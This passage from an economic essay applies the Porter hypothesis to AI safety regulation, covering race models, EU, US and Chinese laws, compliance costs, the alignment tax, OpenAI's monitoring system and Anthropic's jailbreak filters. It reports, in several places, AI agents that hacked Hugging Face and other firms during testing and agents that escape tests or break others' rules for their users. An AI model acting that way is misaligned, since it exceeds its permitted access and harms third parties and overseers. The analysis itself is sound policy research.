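The Chicago researchers also found that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to move more cautiously, because its rivals then slow down too, and all of them may be better off. This directly contradicts the race argument, but it depends on rivals believing the commitment, so a promise that the firm can drop at any time may not work. Rivals respond differently in other models, such as Jensen's, where a careless developer may take more risks when a careful one pulls ahead.

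*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) responds to a proposal by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, to slow AI development so that safety research can catch up. It models two profit-seeking firms and finds that they can slow down without government intervention. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the firms have equal capabilities, both pause when those capabilities are only slightly beyond what safety research can handle, but race when they are far beyond it.

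*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews such models, reports that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. Armstrong and colleagues had found that teams are safest when they know nothing about one another. The findings probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once, so they use information only to judge how much risk they need to take. Firms that interact repeatedly can slow down on condition that their rivals do too, and they need information to check whether their rivals have done so.

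### How a weak rule can reduce safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, examine a rule's effect on two firms that work on the same product. A generalist creates a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. They act in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
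2. The two firms agree how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist builds the model and brings it to a safety level g.
4. The specialist raises safety to a final level d, or withdraws, in which case neither firm earns anything.
5. The firms sell the product and divide the revenue.

In the simplest version, buyers pay more for a safer product, and each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. If the generalist gets a share k of the revenue, the profits in the paper's numerical case are:

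generalist's profit = k × d − g²

specialist's profit = (1 − k) × d − (d − g)²

If the firms split the revenue equally and there is no rule, each adds 0.25 of safety, for a final safety of 0.50. Each stops there because it would pay the full cost of any further improvement but receive only half the added revenue.

The regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below what the firms were already achieving. The generalist can now add no safety. The specialist has to provide all of it, at a cost of 0.2401, but its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it makes a tiny profit and stays. The generalist earns more than before, and the product is less safe.

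Without the rule, this strategy would fail. If the generalist added nothing, the specialist would still add only 0.25, and the generalist's revenue would fall. The rule guarantees that the specialist will make up for what the generalist leaves out.

| | No rule | Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist only | Minimum of 0.50 for the generalist and 1.00 for the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety when the generalist finishes | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
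| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Generalist's profit | 0.1875 | 0.2450 | 0.2500 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.1875 | 0.0049 | 0.2500 |

In the paper's own calculation, the firms can also renegotiate the revenue split under the weak rule. The generalist's share then rises to about 88% and the specialist's profit falls to zero, but final safety is still 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak rule on the specialist alone will backfire whenever both firms receive part of the revenue.

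The stronger rule in the last column raises both firms' profits because it makes each do what the other wants. Together they would earn the most if each added 0.50, but without the rule neither can trust the other to do so. The specialist moves last and could save money by adding only 0.25 after the generalist had added 0.50.

Both minimums matter. If only the specialist had to reach 1.00, the generalist would stop at about 0.29, just enough to keep the specialist from withdrawing, and would take all the profit. The rule can also be too strict. If the regulator raises both minimums in proportion from the unregulated levels of 0.25 and 0.50, both firms earn more than without a rule as long as the minimums stay below three times those levels. At four times, neither firm makes any profit.

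This result resembles the strong version of the Porter hypothesis, since a rule makes the firms it binds richer. But it involves no innovation, and it requires buyers who pay for safety. The model also has no competing supply chain exempt from the rule, so it doesn't show whether the two firms would keep their customers if there were one.

### How the assumptions compare with Porter's

Porter wrote about factories that sold goods year after year, and most AI race models describe something very different.

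| Model or setting | Can a safer competitor still win? | Who bears the harm? | Can safety improve the product or its sales? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Yes, with enough extra capability | Every team | No |
| Han's basic model | No, if the rival is careless throughout | The careless developer | No |
| Jensen and colleagues | Yes, but less often | Every developer | Yes, if θ is negative |
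| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Yes, but less often | Every firm | No |
| Laufer and colleagues | There is no competing supply chain | Both firms, through lower revenue | Yes |
| Porter's factories | Yes, because there is no single prize | Mostly the neighbours | Yes |

A one-sided constraint is ruinous in these models mainly because they assume that the winner takes everything. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that an AI race may have no finish line, with developers competing indefinitely to stay ahead. A very distant prize has a similar effect in Han's model, because the benefit from each round then matters more. With the values in Han's paper and a 60% risk of disaster, a safe developer facing a careless one earns 0.6 a round if nobody detects the carelessness, while its rival's expected earnings are 0.96.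 The safe developer trails but stays in business. In this kind of race, safety usually spreads without a rule, and Han and colleagues find some cases in which regulators should encourage risk-taking.

Fast copying also weakens the race argument. If rivals can reproduce a breakthrough within months, developers gain less from being first and have less reason to skimp on safety to get there. Askell and colleagues note that latecomers can benefit from the leader's research and often do better than the leader. But copying also reduces the reward for safety research, as in Mohr's model, because rivals can adopt a cheaper way to make models safe once one developer finds it.

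The third difference is who suffers when something goes wrong. A factory that polluted a river could stay profitable, so it had little reason to want a strict rule to protect itself. In most of the race models a disaster hurts every developer, which gives them a selfish reason to support shared rules. If the harm falls mainly on the public, that reason disappears, and so does the case for expecting firms to slow down voluntarily. Askell and colleagues warn that developers will spend too little on preventing harm to people who aren't their customers.

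For the Porter hypothesis, the most important assumption in these models is whether safety can improve a product. Armstrong and Han assume that safety only slows a developer down, much as the older economists assumed that a rule only removes options. Their models therefore exclude innovation offsets and are not evidence that the offsets are small. Laufer and colleagues found that firms exceeded the required level of safety when both were regulated and work on safety and work on performance lowered each other's cost. When safety can improve a product, competition can also increase spending on it. In Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), competing firms that build on the same AI model generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, although the model's supplier may spend too little. Such gains depend on buyers who can recognise a safer system,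 and Askell and colleagues doubt that most can.

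## AI safety laws since 2023 set against Porter's conditions

The race models had to assume what a safety rule demands of a developer. The European Union, China and several American states have now written real ones, so it is possible to compare them with the rules that regulated firms coped with best in other industries. Porter's design principles, his critics' replies and the later studies suggest that a law is least likely to weaken the firms it binds under six conditions:

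- The law sets a result and lets each firm choose its method.
- It also binds the firm's rivals in the same market.
- Other large markets are moving towards similar rules.
- Firms can predict what the law will require.
- The firms have enough money and skilled staff to innovate.
- The harm is also a defect that customers would pay to remove.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause serious harm across the EU. *Article 55* requires these developers to test their models, including by attacking them as a hostile user would, and to assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models and computers from attack. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission gained the power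 to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer can show compliance by following a voluntary code. The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each company that signs to write a safety framework stating what levels of risk it will accept and what safeguards it will add at each level. Before selling a model, the company identifies and estimates the risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It must settle the framework at least two weeks before the release, then give regulators an unredacted copy within five business days.

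The EU amended the Act in July 2026. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, explains that the amendment moved the deadlines for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to 2027 and 2028. The amendment did not postpone the duties on frontier models.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, covers the American laws up to June 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to publish a safety framework, report incidents, and assess and reduce catastrophic risks, defined as roughly 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations by companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth as many, with no minimum revenue. Neither state law requires an outside evaluation of the model,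 but Illinois's SB 315, approved in 2026, does.

Since 2023, China has required a security assessment and a content review before a company offers a generative AI service to the public on the mainland. Abiri reports that 346 services had registered by March 2025.

### Procedures instead of results

The Western AI laws mostly require a developer to write down its own limits and then keep to them. Porter recommended that rules set a result instead, but these laws still leave developers free to choose their methods, because they mostly don't prescribe a technology. The EU AI Act lets a company that ignores the Code of Practice prove its compliance by other means. *General-purpose AI models*, a copy of the text as amended in July 2026, still includes this option. Under the Code, a company deserves credit if it achieves equal or better safety more efficiently in some other way.

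But Porter's rules were strict as well as flexible. A factory that could choose its own emission limit would probably choose one it already met, and would have no reason to redesign anything. CSIS found that the heaviest American proposals failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law". A law that requires what firms already do costs them little, but it won't cause much innovation either.

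Regulators have a good reason for not requiring specific results. An inspector can measure the sulphur leaving a smokestack, but there is no accepted way to measure the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, call the dangerous properties of AI models "murky and contested", and point out that researchers disagree about how to measure them and which ones should cause alarm. They think an important purpose of early regulation is to reduce that uncertainty. If regulators succeed, they may later be able to set the kind of limit Porter recommended.

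The Code is demanding in one respect, because companies that sign it will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art" in managing risk, so the standard rises whenever somebody finds a better safeguard. This gives a developer a reason to invent safeguards that its rivals will have to match. But it could also discourage improvement, as the American requirement to use the best available technology did, because a developer that invents an expensive safeguard may never be able to stop using it.

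### Which rivals the laws bind

The AI Act covers any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it trained the model. Like a car emission standard, it therefore puts American developers at no legal disadvantage to Chinese ones in Europe. Enforcement may be less even. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, but none of the large Chinese developers. TechInformed reported the same absence when the first companies signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025).

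Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties, but regulators know less about how they meet them. The first major investigations may also target companies that did sign. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission could open formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December 2026. If regulators pursue only the developers that cooperate, rules that apply to all developers will in practice constrain only some of them.

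The American laws leave out more competitors than the EU's does. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations as of May 2026. About fifteen others had used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, enough to meet the EU's threshold but not California's or New York's. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers publish little about how they train their newest models.

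A model can also be competitive without reaching the threshold. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, did better at mathematics and programming than many frontier models of its time, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. They propose regulating companies by their spending on AI research instead of models by their computing use. This would cover the small models of large developers, but a rival that spent little would still be exempt. The state laws mostly require documents and reports, so a developer loses little when a rival is exempt, but it would lose much more if the laws became strict.

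### What other markets are doing

CSIS compared nine sets of rules, proposals and voluntary commitments and found the same four measures in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, a risk assessment and steps to reduce the risks. A developer can therefore reuse much of its work in several markets. CSIS attributes the similarity mostly to the same companies and experts taking part everywhere. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported California's failed SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the European Code. CSIS doubts that the similarity is a case of the Brussels effect.

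Deadlines for reporting incidents still differ. A developer has 72 hours in New York and usually 15 days in California, while the Code allows between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. The EU also requires developers to assess the risks of large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, which the American laws do not.

Governments are also agreeing on modest rules. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the newer state bills dropped this requirement. California and New York both considered mandatory outside evaluations and then removed them. Abiri notes that the only binding commitment in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety, was to meet again. A developer that goes well beyond these requirements can't count on its rivals having to follow, whereas Cummins could when foreign governments tightened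 their limits on diesel engines.

The US government has meanwhile tried to stop the states from regulating AI. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge their AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them. A month later Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and officials began to consider a compulsory review before release, but the order that followed in June made the review voluntary.

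### Whether developers can plan

Western developers don't need a regulator's approval before each release, so they avoid the delay that the FDA imposes on medical devices. Chinese developers do need approval, and their wait resembles the one Stern found for the first device of its kind. Abiri reports that regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot, an early Chinese chatbot, for about six months. Once officials had standardised the paperwork, most leading Chinese models won approval within weeks.

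In Europe, the main uncertainty is what the law covers. According to Stanciuc, the possible EU cases concern AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and three other firms. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they are put on the market, but the Code also calls for signatories to manage risks during development. A developer could therefore face a fine of 3% of its revenue for conduct it reasonably believed the Act did not cover.

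Delays also make it harder for companies to plan. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, European Union lawmakers acknowledged that late technical standards had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". The postponement helped companies that were not ready, but those that had prepared on time paid early for compliance that their rivals could put off. The delay therefore rewarded the refusal to invest that Porter and van der Linde wanted regulation to prevent.

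Thresholds based on computing are also hard to apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computing it used to generate artificial training data. Suppose it used 8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and 3 × 10²⁵ to generate the data. Counting the data brings the total to 11 × 10²⁵, which is above the American threshold of 10²⁶. Otherwise the model is exempt, and two states could reach different answers for the same model.

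In an order that CSIS dates to 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. No company could have planned for this. The order was a one-sided constraint on an American developer, imposed by the federal government rather than a state or the EU.

### Firms with the means to innovate

This condition is the easiest to satisfy. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier AI and that each system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. These firms resemble the leading manufacturers that coped best with strict environmental policy. California and New York exempt companies with low revenue, and the European Code lets small companies comply in simpler ways.

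Developers may be able to innovate in safety but choose not to. Arbel (2026) writes in *Catalytic Regulation* that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but gave it only 1% to 2%. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, in which only three of seven developers reported substantial testing for large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism. Porter might take this as a sign that developers are overlooking profitable improvements. An economist who disagreed with him would say that developers expect no return from the work. Who is right depends largely on whether customers would pay for safer AI.

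### Faults that customers would pay to remove

A safety measure can protect the customer, other people or both. Let d be the amount by which it lowers the yearly chance of an accident, B the customer's loss in an accident, T everyone else's loss, and c the yearly cost of the measure per customer. If the customer understands the risk:

the customer will pay for the measure if d × B > c

society gains from the measure if d × (B + T) > c

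Suppose a company uses an AI agent that has a 2% chance each year of ignoring an instruction and destroying records worth $500,000. A safeguard that costs the developer $3,000 a year to provide lowers the chance to 0.5%, which saves the company an average of $7,500 a year. Both gain if the developer charges between $3,000 and $7,500 a year for it. If a law led the developer to discover this safeguard, the developer's profit from it would be an innovation offset of the kind Porter described.

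Suppose a different safeguard, also costing $3,000, stops a model from helping terrorists. It lowers the yearly chance of an attack through any one customer's account by one in two million, and an attack would cost the public $10 billion. So the safeguard is worth $5,000 a year to the public but almost nothing to the customer. A rival without it can charge $3,000 less for a product that works just as well for that customer.

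Most safety problems with AI models are closer to one of these cases than the other:

| Problem | Who mainly suffers | Who would pay to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent ignores its user's instructions | The customer | The customer |
| An outsider takes control of a customer's agent | The customer | The customer |
| A thief copies the model | The developer, and the public if the thief misuses it | The developer |
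| An agent breaks another firm's rules to finish its user's task | The other firm | Nobody, unless the customer is liable |
| Agents escape a test and attack another firm | The other firm | The developer, if it fears penalties or lost trust |
| A model helps a user to build a weapon | The public | Nobody in the market |

The laws mainly address harms that customers have the least reason to pay developers to prevent. All the American bills that CSIS compared cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and they count only harm on the scale of a disaster. A company whose AI agent destroys $500,000 worth of its records has suffered a serious loss, but California's law sets the threshold for a catastrophe 2,000 times higher. The strong version of the Porter hypothesis is therefore least plausible for these laws' central duties.

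Buyer demand for safety is more plausible for the risk that developers lose control of their models, which SB 53 added and several later state bills copied. An agent that evades its developer's limits may also evade its user's. The firms that agents attacked during testing were not buying those agents, but buyers still have reason to care about such incidents because the same agents might one day work inside their own networks.

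The developer can give every customer a better product by training the agent to respect limits. If it only isolates its test computers more thoroughly, it protects outsiders but sells the same agent as before, like a factory that treats its waste instead of redesigning its process. A regulator may still reasonably demand isolation first, because it works sooner.

Customers want an agent to obey their own instructions, but they may not mind if it breaks someone else's rules on their behalf. An agent that gets around a website's restrictions may finish more bookings or collect more data than one that stops. In such cases the safer agent is a worse product for its buyer, even though it is otherwise more reliable.

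Safeguards against misuse can also make a product worse for honest users. A filter that refuses all questions about viruses, for example, will block medical researchers as well as terrorists. The Code encourages developers to build more precise safeguards, which reduce biological risks without removing useful medical abilities, though it says this takes more technical effort. A developer that succeeds will win back the researchers' business, but this only reduces the compliance cost, because at best the researchers get the product they would have had with no filter.

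Protecting a model from theft is different because it benefits the developer directly, whether or not customers value it. A thief who copies the model gets for nothing what the developer paid to create. Developers therefore have their own reason to invest in security, though they will probably invest too little to prevent the harm a thief could do to the public.

### What customers can see

Customers will not pay for a safer product if they cannot tell that it is safer. Ford promoted safety in 1956 and offered seat belts for an extra $9 but, according to Arbel, gained no competitive edge. Henry Ford II reportedly complained that his executive Robert McNamara was selling safety while Chevrolet was selling cars. In 1959 Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt, let its competitors use the design and, in Arbel's account, built one of the best-known brands in the industry.

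Arbel concludes that AI needs a similar "Volvo moment", but Volvo's fame doesn't prove that the seat belt increased its profits. Seat belts are also a more favourable case than a safeguard against bioterrorism, because they protect the person who buys the car and are easy to understand, yet Ford still couldn't profit from them.

Safety is also much harder to judge in an AI model than in a car. Arbel cites studies that found that scores on safety tests correlate closely with a model's general ability. If safety improves with ability, customers who pay for the most capable model also get some safety. But the tests may only be measuring ability, in which case a customer who compares the scores learns little about safety.

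Arbel proposes a certificate for safe AI systems and a tax credit for customers who buy them. The certificate would work like Germany's Blue Angel label, and the credit would pay for protection that benefits other people. For a customer who spends $40,000 a year on AI, a 10% credit is worth $4,000, more than the $3,000 cost of the safeguard against terrorism. Foreign developers would have the same reason to qualify as American ones. But the certificate would need a reliable test of safety, and Arbel acknowledges that nobody yet has a complete set of criteria.

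Legal liability could have a similar effect. If a company had to pay for the damage its agent did to others, part of T in the formula would move into B. The company would then want a safer agent, much as Californian employers had their own financial reasons to prevent injuries.

### The Porter hypothesis in the AI debate

Commentators have used Porter's work to defend AI regulation since at least 2023. In Porter and van der Linde's 1995 article, regulation's effect on innovation depends on how a rule is designed, not on the industry's age. Chatterjee (2023), in *Let’s not forget Porter’s Hypothesis when regulating AI*, instead credits Porter with the view that regulation may harm innovation while an industry is young but encourage it later, which would be an argument for waiting to regulate.

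Abiri makes the stronger claim that a meta-analysis of 58 studies confirms that environmental rules "consistently drive innovation rather than suppress it". In a footnote, Abiri cites Cohen and Tubb and describes them as finding that strict but flexible regulation typically raises productivity. This doesn't match their study, which pooled 103 publications on productivity and competitiveness, not innovation, and most often found no significant effect.

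The number 58 and the finding about innovation do match the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, so Abiri may have confused the two. Their result supports only the weak version of the hypothesis. Abiri uses the claim to argue that countries need not sacrifice competitiveness for safety, which would require evidence for the strong version.

Much of Abiri's other evidence compares good regulation with bad regulation rather than with no regulation. The FDA's typical review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process in 1992 and later years. This is a good reason to fund regulators properly and give them deadlines, but a company that faced no review would be faster still. Similarly, a British programme that let financial firms test products under supervision made approval 40% quicker than the regulator's usual process. Firms that completed the tests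 also raised far more money than others, but this may be because the programme attracted promising firms.

As early data from "AI-specific regulation", Abiri's article cites a survey about cryptocurrencies and other digital assets, not AI. In that survey, 57% of institutional investors called clear regulation the main stimulus for growth in digital assets. In another example, IBM reports that common standards for tracking data cut the time needed to clear outside data by 58%. This may be a real process offset, but IBM was describing its own internal programme, not the effect of a law.

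Abiri's evidence on American export controls shows why the versions of the hypothesis must be considered separately. Abiri reports that a study of thirty semiconductor companies found no sign that the controls had hindered innovation, and that the affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents, but also that new controls cost the chipmaker Nvidia $8 billion in sales in one quarter.

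### The case that regulation helps China

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, takes the opposite side. Its 2026 paper, *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, argues that America's allies are weakening American AI companies. The paper's main example is the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law for the largest online platforms. Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with it, equal to a year's work by 355 engineers. This is the opportunity cost that economists had raised as an objection to Porter. It is real, but 355 engineers were about 0.5% of Meta's roughly 70,000 employees.

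The DMA is also a better example of a one-sided constraint than the AI Act. ITIF points out that its strictest rules covered five American companies and only one Chinese service. Microsoft delayed its AI assistant in Europe because it was unsure what the DMA required, which supports Porter's advice to make rules predictable. But the DMA regulates competition, not safety, so neither example shows what a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities would cost.

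The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) reports that American companies have paid 83% of all fines under the GDPR but supply only 10% of the EU's imports of information and communications services. The comparison is misleading because many American companies serve Europe through subsidiaries in Ireland, whose sales are not imports from the United States. Fines also don't include the cost of complying with the law. ITIF warns of fines of up to 7% of worldwide revenue under the AI Act, but the limit for developers of general-purpose models is 3%.

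ITIF claims that Chinese developers face "no comparable burden at home". Abiri cites ERNIE Bot's delay as evidence against this, but the delay is also evidence that a safety review can slow a developer down. But China's rules do little to hold its developers back abroad, because they apply to services for the public in mainland China. An American company competing with a Chinese one in Brazil can't assume that its rival has passed any safety review for the product it sells there.

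ITIF cites a study by the research organisation RAND as evidence that China is gaining. According to RAND, Chinese language models' share of the world market rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The largest gains were in developing countries. ITIF doesn't show that Chinese models gained more where American companies faced stricter rules. R1 was also unusually cheap, which would have attracted customers in poorer countries whatever the EU required of its American competitors.

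## What safety constraints have cost AI developers

A safety constraint can cost a developer money, make its models less capable or delay them. So far, Western laws have mostly required documents, tests and reports, and the largest costs on record come from limits that developers set for themselves. The costs of legal and self-imposed constraints should be counted separately, because what a company spends on guarding its own computers is not evidence against a law that doesn't require it.

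### Official estimates and Meta's hours

When the European Commission published the first draft of the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together that is 5% to 9% of the system's value. The Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, calculated the same year that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the Commission's cost study, objected that the study's highest overhead, 17%, applied only to high-risk systems at firms that did none of the required work already.

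Neither figure covers the duties on frontier developers, which lawmakers added later. California's fiscal analyses don't provide that cost either, because they estimate what a bill will cost the state rather than the companies.

ITIF's figure of 590,000 engineering hours for the Digital Markets Act presumably comes from Meta, which opposed the law, because only Meta could count its engineers' time. At $300,000 a year each, the 355 engineers would have cost about $107 million, less than 0.1% of Meta's 2023 revenue of about $135 billion. ITIF describes the work as paperwork, but the law also required Meta to change its products, for example by letting other messaging services connect to WhatsApp.

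### An estimate of 1% to 2%

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander roughly estimated what safety testing would cost under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already tested public models for similar dangers, and Alexander guessed their yearly budgets at $5 million and $15 million. He raised the total to $25 million because companies pay higher salaries. Training GPT-6 would probably cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so testing would cost at most a thousandth as much as training.

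People who worked at AI companies told Alexander that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay. They suggested raising the estimate tenfold, to 1% of training costs. Alexander then added another 1% for measures that safety campaigners were likely to ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

Alexander credits the United States with ten times China's computing power and equates this with a lead of one to two years. Adding 2% to the cost of training shrinks the ratio from 10 to about 9.8. If every equal percentage of computing power is worth the same amount of time, the loss is:

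lost time = lead × log(1 + added cost) ÷ log(10)

An added cost of 2% therefore takes three to six days off the lead. Alexander concedes that a rule could add 10%, and that ten such rules might accumulate. Together they would double the cost of training and take four to seven months off the lead, which would matter in a close race. Selling advanced chips to China would matter more, according to projections Alexander cites, because it could cut the American advantage in computing power to about twofold.

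Rohit Krishnan replied in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, accepting most of these premises but not the conclusion. Krishnan mainly objects that a company can't separate safety testing from the rest of its work. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in its legal department, but Krishnan argues that the department slows the business by far more than 2.5% because other people must wait for its decisions. Krishnan also fears that rules will expand over time, as financial regulation did after 2008, and that talented young researchers will avoid companies with heavy compliance work. One reader answered that many of the strong researchers they knew had moved to Anthropic, which suggests that caution can also attract staff.

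Alexander's estimate already includes some friction, since the people who raised it tenfold did so to account for delay and complexity. The dispute is about whether ten times is enough. By the formula above, rules would have to add between 10% and 21% to training costs to take a month off the lead, so friction would have to cost 100 to 200 times as much as the testing itself. Friction could be that large, but the Facebook example doesn't show that it is, because Krishnan doesn't measure how much the lawyers slow the company down. Krishnan also grants that most of the rules now on offer don't seem to have this effect yet.

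### A monitoring system that costs 20%

OpenAI voluntarily adopted a safeguard that costs far more than Alexander estimates the laws do. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes this safeguard, a new monitoring system. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it generates each word or word fragment, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

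OpenAI estimates that its safety monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use when they run. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the company will not bill customers for the monitoring, so OpenAI must absorb the expense.

The 20% applies only to the work being monitored. If that work takes up 40% of a company's computing, the system adds 8% to the total, which by Alexander's conversion would shorten the American lead over China by 12 to 24 days. If the system monitored everything, the loss would be one to two months. This supports Krishnan's view that safety can cost much more than a team of testers. But no law required OpenAI to build this system. It did so after its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it might have needed much of the same protection without any regulation.

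### The alignment tax

Researchers began to measure the alignment tax when they first trained language models to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded GPT-3 for answers that people preferred. The new models did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers recovered much of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training.

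The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. People also preferred the answers of a model with the extra training and only 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Customers who wanted a useful assistant would hardly have noticed the lower test scores. In the same year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that training models to be helpful and harmless lowered the test scores of small models, but that their largest models scored as well as before or better.

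The loss of capability from safety training reappeared with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, gave safety training to models that had already learned to reason. The models complied with fewer harmful requests, but they also solved fewer reasoning problems. This decline was much larger when the training examples were blunt refusals than when they included reasoning. Part of the loss may therefore come from crude training material, which a developer can improve.

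A developer can also leave the model as it is and put filters around it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) tested such filters on 10,000 prompts designed to extract forbidden information. The filters cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. A year later, Anthropic published a version that screens all traffic with a cheap detector and sends only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. This version added about 1% to the running cost and refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests.

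This is the kind of rapid innovation that the weak version of the Porter hypothesis predicts, although Anthropic set the constraint itself. But it only lowers the compliance cost, as a cheaper way to treat pollution would.

### When safety work improves the model

The alignment tax can also be negative. Krishnan, although sceptical of regulation, argues that much of what people call AI safety is ordinary engineering, such as getting a model to do what its user asks, avoid inventing facts and not flatter people. A company could call this work "product". InstructGPT is the clearest example, because the training that made it easier to control also made people prefer it.

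OpenAI had a similar experience with a model that works on one task for a long time. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff who used it internally saw failures that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access. It then trained the model further, added monitoring of whole sessions and gave users more control over what the model was doing. A customer who gives an agent a long task would want all three changes, though perhaps not the suspension.

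Alexander adds that safety rules may also benefit a whole country. SB 53 makes developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and a data centre that can contain a rogue AI is also harder for a foreign spy to break into. Krishnan replies that companies already guard models worth billions of dollars, and that theft doesn't seem to explain China's progress. If so, the law adds little to what developers would do anyway.

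The same problem affects most examples of a negative tax. A developer that would have made its model more reliable without a rule gains nothing from the rule. An improvement counts as an innovation offset only if the developer would otherwise have missed it, as Robbins, the jewellery maker, had missed its closed water loop. OpenAI's long-running model is a closer match than InstructGPT because the company discovered the failures only after its existing tests had missed them, but it was responding to an incident, not a law.

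### Kimi K3.1 Pro without its hacking data

Developers rarely publish what a model could have done without a constraint. The Chinese company Moonshot did so in October 2026 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. Developers cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so they have to restrict it before release.

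According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot did not set out to teach the model to hack. The ability grew as the company scaled up later stages of training, partly because general programming data contained security material. Moonshot removed this material, along with security exercises, but kept ordinary programming tasks. It then compared the version it would release with one trained on the material, giving each three attempts per task to break into software such as the Linux kernel.

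| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting real software flaws | 81.0% | 90.5% with the hacking data; 85.7% for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash; 33.3% for the older Kimi K3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, for coding agents | 65.7% | 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5; 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra |
| BenchCAD, for rebuilding 3D objects as code | 92.7% | 96.2% and 95.9% for two closed models |
| Long programming tasks | 61.2 | 55.95 for Kimi K3 |
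| False claims on difficult prompts (lower is better) | 8.3% | 23.4% for Kimi K3 |

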